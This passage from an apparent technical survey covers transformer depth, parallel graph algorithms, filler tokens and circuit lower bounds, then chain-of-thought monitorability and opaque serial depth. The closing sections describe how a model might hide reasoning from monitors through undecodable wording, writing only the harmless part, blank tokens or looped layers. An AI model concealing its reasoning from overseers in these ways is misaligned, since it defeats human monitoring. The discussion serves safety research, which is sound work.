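| Search | shortest path, diameter | O(log N) | $O(N^{1/2+\varepsilon})$ |

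The problems in the second class are equivalent to connectivity, and those in the third to shortest paths, up to a constant number of MPC rounds. Connectivity needs no blank tokens. A single-layer transformer can solve connectivity, shortest paths or cycle detection only if its width times its number of heads is nearly N.

They then trained transformers with 60 million parameters on 1,000 or 100,000 graphs and fine-tuned a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1,000 graphs. They compared both with three graph networks. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of the transformers and of a message-passing network, which was the best of the three graph networks in nearly every case.

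| Task | Graph network, 1,000 | Graph network, 100,000 | Small transformer, 1,000 | Small transformer, 100,000 | Large transformer, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of a vertex | 99.4 | 99.8 | 31.6 | 91.7 | 68.8 |
| Finding a cycle | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Connectivity | 94.0 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Shortest path | 66.8 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 97.1 | 92.8 |

More data helped the small transformer far more than it helped the graph network. The graph network did better on tasks that depend mostly on a vertex's neighbours, since a transformer has to learn which tokens are neighbours. The transformer did better on connectivity and shortest paths once it had enough data.

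The classes do not predict which tasks a transformer learns best. In theory, a transformer needs only one layer to compute a vertex's degree, but the small transformer scored lower on this task than on shortest paths. The large transformer counted edges correctly only 45 per cent of the time. The paper's text says that the graph network beats the small transformer on shortest paths even with more data, and that only the large model comes close to solving the task. Its tables show the opposite.

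These results do not test the depth bounds either, because the benchmark's random graphs have very small cycles, unlike the long cycles that make connectivity hard. The connectivity scores also have a high baseline, since one of the other graph networks scored 83.8 per cent with either amount of data, perhaps by always giving the more common answer.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) gives more direct evidence of a parallel algorithm. In transformers trained on graph connectivity, each vertex's vector stored a set of vertices reachable from it, and successive layers merged these sets, so the distance covered could grow exponentially with depth. This algorithm explained almost all the examples tested. But training became harder as the graphs grew, and larger models did not help.

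### Computing behind dots

Blank tokens give a transformer more room for parallel work, but a network has to learn to use them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this with a version of 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do.

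A network with four layers and 34 million parameters was trained to determine whether any three of its inputs sum to zero, and could use a row of dots before answering. In the intended solution, the network adds one pair of inputs at each dot, then checks in the next layer for a third input that cancels the sum. At the final token, it checks whether there was a match at any dot. For 12 inputs of three digits each, accuracy was 100 per cent with dots and 66 per cent without, which is close to chance. For six inputs, the network did not need dots.

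To test whether the dots helped the network compute its answer, Pfau and colleagues froze a network trained on 14 inputs and retrained only its last attention layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent with 60 per cent of the original dots. A control network, whose task was easy enough to solve without dots, reached perfect accuracy with 2 per cent of them.

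The gain from dots appeared only with special training data. Half of the successful network's training examples replaced the dots with written sums for all the pairs, which demonstrated a method the network could carry out in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on 14 inputs stayed at about 71 per cent in all three runs, no better than without dots. They also trained networks on written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning. In eight of nine such runs, the training failed to transfer to dots, and in the ninth the network hardly used the dots.

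A four-layer network may be large enough to solve the task without dots, even though the trained one failed. By a rough calculation from the known bounds, which Pfau and colleagues consider unrealistic, ten million parameters might be enough for lists of up to 10,000 inputs. The dots may have helped mainly by making a solution easier to find.

In 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from such filler tokens on common benchmarks, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that frontier-scale models carry out multi-step reasoning over dots or counting sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". It also reports that earlier work had found gains in commercial models. Interventions showed that the filler positions carry information the answer depends on, and an automatic method recovered intermediate values from the activations at those positions. Models can therefore acquire this ability without special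 supervision on a task like 3SUM.

### Nested expressions of any depth

Most of these networks fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) avoid this by building part of the algorithm into a looped transformer. Each pass through the loop evaluates all the innermost brackets at once. The expression ((1 or 0) and (not 0)) becomes (1 and 1) after the first pass and 1 after the second. The network stops when no brackets remain.

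Small networks were trained on three tasks: Boolean logic, arithmetic modulo 10, and ListOps, a benchmark with operations such as maximum and median. For each task, a network trained on expressions nested one or two levels deep made no errors on 100 test expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, some with more than 41,000 tokens. The networks had only 280 to 4,416 parameters. All ten training runs converged for arithmetic, and nine of ten converged for each of the other tasks.

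The accuracy of a standard looped transformer with the same training examples fell to between 10 and 23 per cent on arithmetic at depth 3, depending on its position codes, and was close to chance on Boolean logic. On arithmetic and ListOps, only one run in five learned even the training depths. Ito and colleagues set the number of passes for these networks, so stopping too early or too late does not explain the failure.

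The successful network succeeds because its designers built in a mechanism for adding up brackets, attention that cannot cross from one innermost bracket to another, and weights rounded to a few values. It still had to learn which symbols open and close a bracket, which tokens to combine, and the table of results. It also needs fully bracketed input and operations in which order does not matter. Ito and colleagues therefore show that training can complete an exact parallel algorithm, but not that an ordinary transformer would discover one.

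The rigid design also makes the result easy to check. Boolean logic has only ten different innermost brackets: four with "and", four with "or" and two with "not". If a trained network correctly finds the innermost brackets and evaluates all ten, it will give the right answer at every nesting depth.

### Designing a test

A test of depth should prevent any single token from storing the whole input. In the k-hop task, a larger alphabet helps because each hop then goes back further. With 30 letters, 16 hops span about 460 tokens, so a width of 128 would be well below the input length. The tester should then train models of every depth on every k and check whether the largest k learned doubles with each added layer.

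Testing a trained network on longer inputs checks both whether it can handle new positions and whether it can solve a larger problem. Randomly shifting the position codes during training separates the two by making the later positions familiar. Some algorithms also need more layers for longer inputs. A seven-layer scan, for example, covers only 128 symbols, so a network that fails at 200 may still have learned the scan.

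Changing the test distribution is most informative when two candidate algorithms give different answers on the new inputs. For connectivity, every graph could be either one long cycle or two shorter ones with the same total number of edges, so a network that only counts edges could do no better than guess.

Causal interventions need a prediction made in advance. In the earlier string d e c d b c a b a, pointer doubling makes position 9 read the two-hop pointer stored at position 6, which leads to an e. If a tester replaces that pointer and its stored letter with a pointer to position 3 and the letter c, the four-hop answer at position 9 should change from e to c. It would not change this way in a network that computes the answer from a copy of the whole string. Attention maps alone are not enough to tell the two networks apart.

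The number of runs matters most for negative results. If one run in ten finds a solution, the chance of at least one success is 41 per cent in five runs and 88 per cent in 20. The best run shows whether training can find a solution, and the median shows whether it usually does. Runs that reach the same accuracy still need separate inspection, because Li and colleagues found different algorithms in models that differed only in the order of their training data.

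## What a simulation theorem is evidence of

A simulation theorem shows only that some network of a given shape could run the algorithm. An experiment can show whether a particular trained network does. People still cite these theorems, and the matching lower bounds, in arguments about particular language models.

### From suitable weights to a trained model

A construction can refute a claim of impossibility. For example, a transformer can follow a chain of 1,024 look-ups in 12 layers by pointer doubling, which disproves the claim that the chain cannot be longer than the number of layers. A single set of weights is enough to prove this, even if it was chosen by hand.

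To conclude that a given trained model does the task, one needs four more premises:

1. The model is at least as large as the construction, with all constants included.
2. Its numbers have enough bits.
3. The input has the form that the construction expects.
4. Training has led to weights that do the task.

For pointer doubling, any modern language model satisfies the first premise, since each token needs to keep only a few numbers. The second premise takes some care, because with 1,000 positions on a circle, the attention scores of neighbours differ by only about 0.00002, which is too small a difference for the 16-bit format bfloat16 to represent near 1. The network would need a different position code. Only experiments can establish the fourth premise.

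### A million edges and 60 layers

Suppose someone claims that a 60-layer language model can decide in a single pass whether a graph with a million edges is connected, citing the result of Sanford and colleagues that O(log D) layers are enough for graphs of diameter D. The diameter is at most a million, and log₂ of a million is about 20, so 60 layers seem more than enough.

The margin disappears once we include the constants. Sanford and colleagues write a graph as a list of vertex pairs, so a graph with a million edges takes two million tokens. If the simulated machines have four words of memory, the message slots require about 357,000 numbers per token. A model with 4,096 numbers per token could simulate only machines with one word of memory, which cannot store both ends of an edge.

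Depth is also a problem. With two million words of input and four words per machine, just adding up a list takes 11 rounds. If the protocol needs one such step for each of 20 doublings, the transformer needs about 220 layers. A diameter of 32 takes only five doublings, so the transformer would need about 55 layers, which would just fit. The construction also lets each token compute any function, whereas a real perceptron has a fixed size.

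Limited precision is easier to fix. Telling two million positions apart takes 21 bits, and bfloat16 can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256, but a network can spread a position over several numbers, for example as binary digits.

The input format is harder to match. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window, about an eighth of what the list needs. The theorem also assumes one token per vertex. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would need several tokens for most of a million vertex names, which makes the list even longer. And the construction has no causal mask, unlike most language models. A causal model could get around this by adding a block of two million blank tokens for every layer and having each block attend to the one before it. For 60 layers, that adds 120 million tokens.

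Finally, training would have to find the weights. Text from the internet contains few lists of a million edges, and on random graphs a network could get most examples right just by counting edges. The number of edges is also a poor measure of difficulty. A graph with 2,000 vertices and a million edges has about half of all possible edges, and in almost every such graph any two vertices are at most two steps apart.

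The theorem therefore does not support the claim about the 60-layer model. The matching lower bound does not refute the claim either, because the conjecture it depends on specifies no constant. An explicit 60-layer network for inputs of this length would be better evidence, as would a test of the trained model on long cycles.

### From lower bounds to the limits of language models

Other papers infer limits on language models from proofs that small networks fail. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for a cause of hallucinations in the architecture itself. They start with a model that gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father, although the prompt contained both the father's name and his date of birth. Answering correctly requires composing two functions, "father of" and "birthday of".

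They prove that a single layer with H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number cannot compose all functions on n objects if

$$H(d+1)\,p < n\log_2 n.$$

The proof resembles the one with Alice and Bob. The layer cannot pick out the father's birthday before the father is identified, so it would have to pass on the whole list of birthdays, which takes n log₂ n bits. If it passes on R bits fewer than that, it answers at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of random questions incorrectly.

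This bound has no hidden constants, so we can apply it to a layer of realistic size. With 32 heads of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048, and the bound starts to apply at about 5,300 people. For 10,000 people, it implies an error rate of at least 17 per cent. It does not apply to two facts about one family, so it cannot explain the mistake about Chopin's father. It also cannot explain the mistakes by language models on small examples that Peng and colleagues report as anecdotal evidence.

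The bound also covers only one layer. Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper transformers have the same weakness, but three layers can do two look-ups by pointer doubling. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the bound to state-space models, but again only for a single layer, a much narrower result than its title suggests.

Peng and colleagues' separate argument for deeper transformers depends on an unproved assumption about memory and requires sufficiently large inputs. They had themselves objected that Hahn's earlier proofs about parity seemed to matter only for unrealistically large inputs.

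A more basic limitation of class membership is that proving a task lies outside TC0 doesn't show that a particular model fails at a particular length. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the number of layers as constant and the input length as unlimited, whereas a real model has a fixed context window. For any fixed length, a shallow circuit can compute every yes-or-no function by listing all the inputs it should accept. Only bounds with explicit sizes, such as the one that starts at 5,300 people, can show failure at a particular length.

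### What written steps and tools change

These bounds concern a single pass through the network, but the most capable AI systems use many passes to write long chains of reasoning, and they can also run programs. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes some of their results from November 2026. Anthropic released an AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis and then one of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof of VP ≠ VNP later the same day.

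These achievements are consistent with the lower bounds. A 60-layer model that writes 100,000 tokens can apply up to six million layers in sequence, and with polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve every problem in P. A model that can run code can write a short program that decides connectivity by going through a million edges one by one, instead of deciding it in its own layers.

Lower bounds and theorem proving also have different standards of success. A lower bound shows that a network gives a wrong answer on at least one input, or on some fraction of inputs. A system proves a theorem if it produces one correct proof, however many failed attempts it discards. So the November proofs don't refute the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, and that conjecture gave no reason to expect the proofs to fail.

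### Reading circuit classes off real models

In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), Lance Fortnow argues in the other direction, from the success of AI to the power of circuits. Fortnow had regarded nonuniformity, the freedom to use a different circuit for every input length, as mostly a technicality, but now compares nonuniform circuits to trained weights, which a long training process finds once and which are new for each larger model. Fortnow takes nonuniform TC0 as a rough model of neural networks and concludes from recent progress that these circuits are far more powerful than anyone expected. No known proof contradicts this. Researchers have not even been able to show that any problem in NEXP, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time, is beyond such circuits.

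A reader objected that larger models have more layers, so their depth should not count as constant. Fortnow replied that it is "admittedly hard to match asymptotics with real-world implementations" and that networks seemed to be getting shallower and wider, though "shallow" still meant hundreds of layers.

A single model cannot show how depth grows with context length n. At a million tokens, 100 layers could be a constant, 5 log₂ n, or √n/10. A series of models is better evidence, but even that hardly distinguishes constant from logarithmic depth, because log₂ n grows only from 11 to 20 when the context grows from 2,000 tokens to a million.

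A bigger problem with Fortnow's conclusion is that the most impressive systems write out their steps, which makes the whole computation far deeper than a single forward pass. Their success is therefore weak evidence about what constant-depth circuits can do.

### Whether long reasoning has to be visible

If a model can do long computations only by writing tokens, people who read the tokens may be able to see what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on this. In a standard transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and only a written token can carry it back to the first layer. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

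They distinguish needing to reason in writing from merely tending to. A model that writes out its plans from habit might stop if it learned that someone was reading them, but one that needs to write them out would lose the ability to carry them out if it stopped.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, a reader may not notice anything. Korbak and colleagues point out that the model might use words with meanings that people cannot decode, or write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. They expect models to use words roughly as people do because models learn to predict human text, but this expectation is based on training and does not follow from the depth bounds. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning.

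### Measuring hidden depth

Applying the argument to a particular model requires knowing how much serial computation the model can do between written tokens. The number of layers is an imprecise measure because researchers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuit depth instead. They break the computation into gates with at most two inputs and measure the longest path that does not pass through an interpretable value, such as a written token. For example, multiplying four pairs of numbers and adding the products takes one stage for the products and two for the sum, so its depth is 3.

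For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, they obtain

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

for T tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Going from 1,024 tokens to that maximum of 131,072 adds only 140. These figures are upper bounds, since there is no practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a network.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the measure further. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per token and S tokens:

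$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17).$$

For the 60-layer model from the connectivity example, with 4,096 numbers per token and two million tokens, this is 60 × (48 + 21 + 17) = 5,160. Among open models with written reasoning, they found none above 17,000, and they report that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years.

The result depends heavily on which values count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma writes a whole block of tokens and revises it over many steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the values passed between steps are interpretable, and 28.6 times if they are not.

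Sheffield and colleagues want developers to be able to calculate the depth before training, so they count a token as interpretable if the model first learned to use it by imitating material that people can understand and the developers have not since changed what kind of data it represents. The token still counts if later training makes the text unreadable. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through these tokens, but people may not be able to read it.

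### Shortcuts, blank tokens and loops

The simulation theorems weaken the argument from necessity, because a task with many steps may have a shallow parallel solution. A transformer can compose a million permutations in 20 layers without writing any intermediate steps. The argument holds only for tasks that have no shallow parallel solution.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest planning in Markov decision processes, a formal model of choices with uncertain outcomes. Circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve this problem if widely believed conjectures hold. But nobody has proved anything similar for planning a cyberattack. A bound would also need explicit constants to be useful, because a circuit several thousand gates deep can do a great deal of computation.

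Training can also move steps from the text into the network's layers without changing the architecture, as it did in the work on parity. Sheffield and colleagues do not count this as an increase in depth, because the network's longest path stays the same.

Blank tokens add room for parallel work but hardly any depth. They also make the length of a text a less reliable guide to how much reasoning it shows, because a reader cannot tell from a row of dots what the network is computing at those positions.

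Looping does add depth. The table uses the formula above for the 60-layer model with two million tokens.

| Change | Depth between interpretable tokens | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,160 | written steps |
| The model learns to skip steps | 5,160 | fewer written steps |
| Two million blank tokens | 5,220 | blanks |
| All layers run twice | 10,320 | possibly fewer written steps |
| 1,000 steps that feed back vectors instead of tokens | 5,160,000 | none of these steps |

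Looping became a public controversy in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that OpenAI had used looped layers in part of its Astra model. Critics worried less about Astra itself than that it would set a precedent for models whose reasoning nobody could read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

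Sebastian Raschka points out that repeated layers add hidden computation before the next token, just as more ordinary layers would, and do not by themselves suppress written reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that this looping passes no extra hidden state from one token to the next, so the serial depth stays bounded.

That bound depends on what each pass can read. If the first pass at one token could read what the last pass stored at the previous token, hidden computation could continue from token to token. Its depth would then grow with the length of the text, even with only two passes per token.

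A model that does one step per layer can do twice as many steps with twice as many layers. With pointer doubling, going from six layers to 12 increases the number of hops from 16 to 1,024. How much a given increase in depth changes the amount a model needs to write can therefore vary greatly, depending on the task and on what training has found.

A model's depth limits how much serial computation it can do, but it may do less, so researchers also test directly how well models reason without writing out steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reason better this way when their base model predicts text better, and that some architectural changes also help. The improvement associated with better text prediction does not require extra depth, so models may be learning to use their existing layers better.

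The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This decline may be partly reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) shows that training can make written reasoning more informative to a monitor, including in models where it had become less informative. How well these gains survive further training remains uncertain, especially as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.
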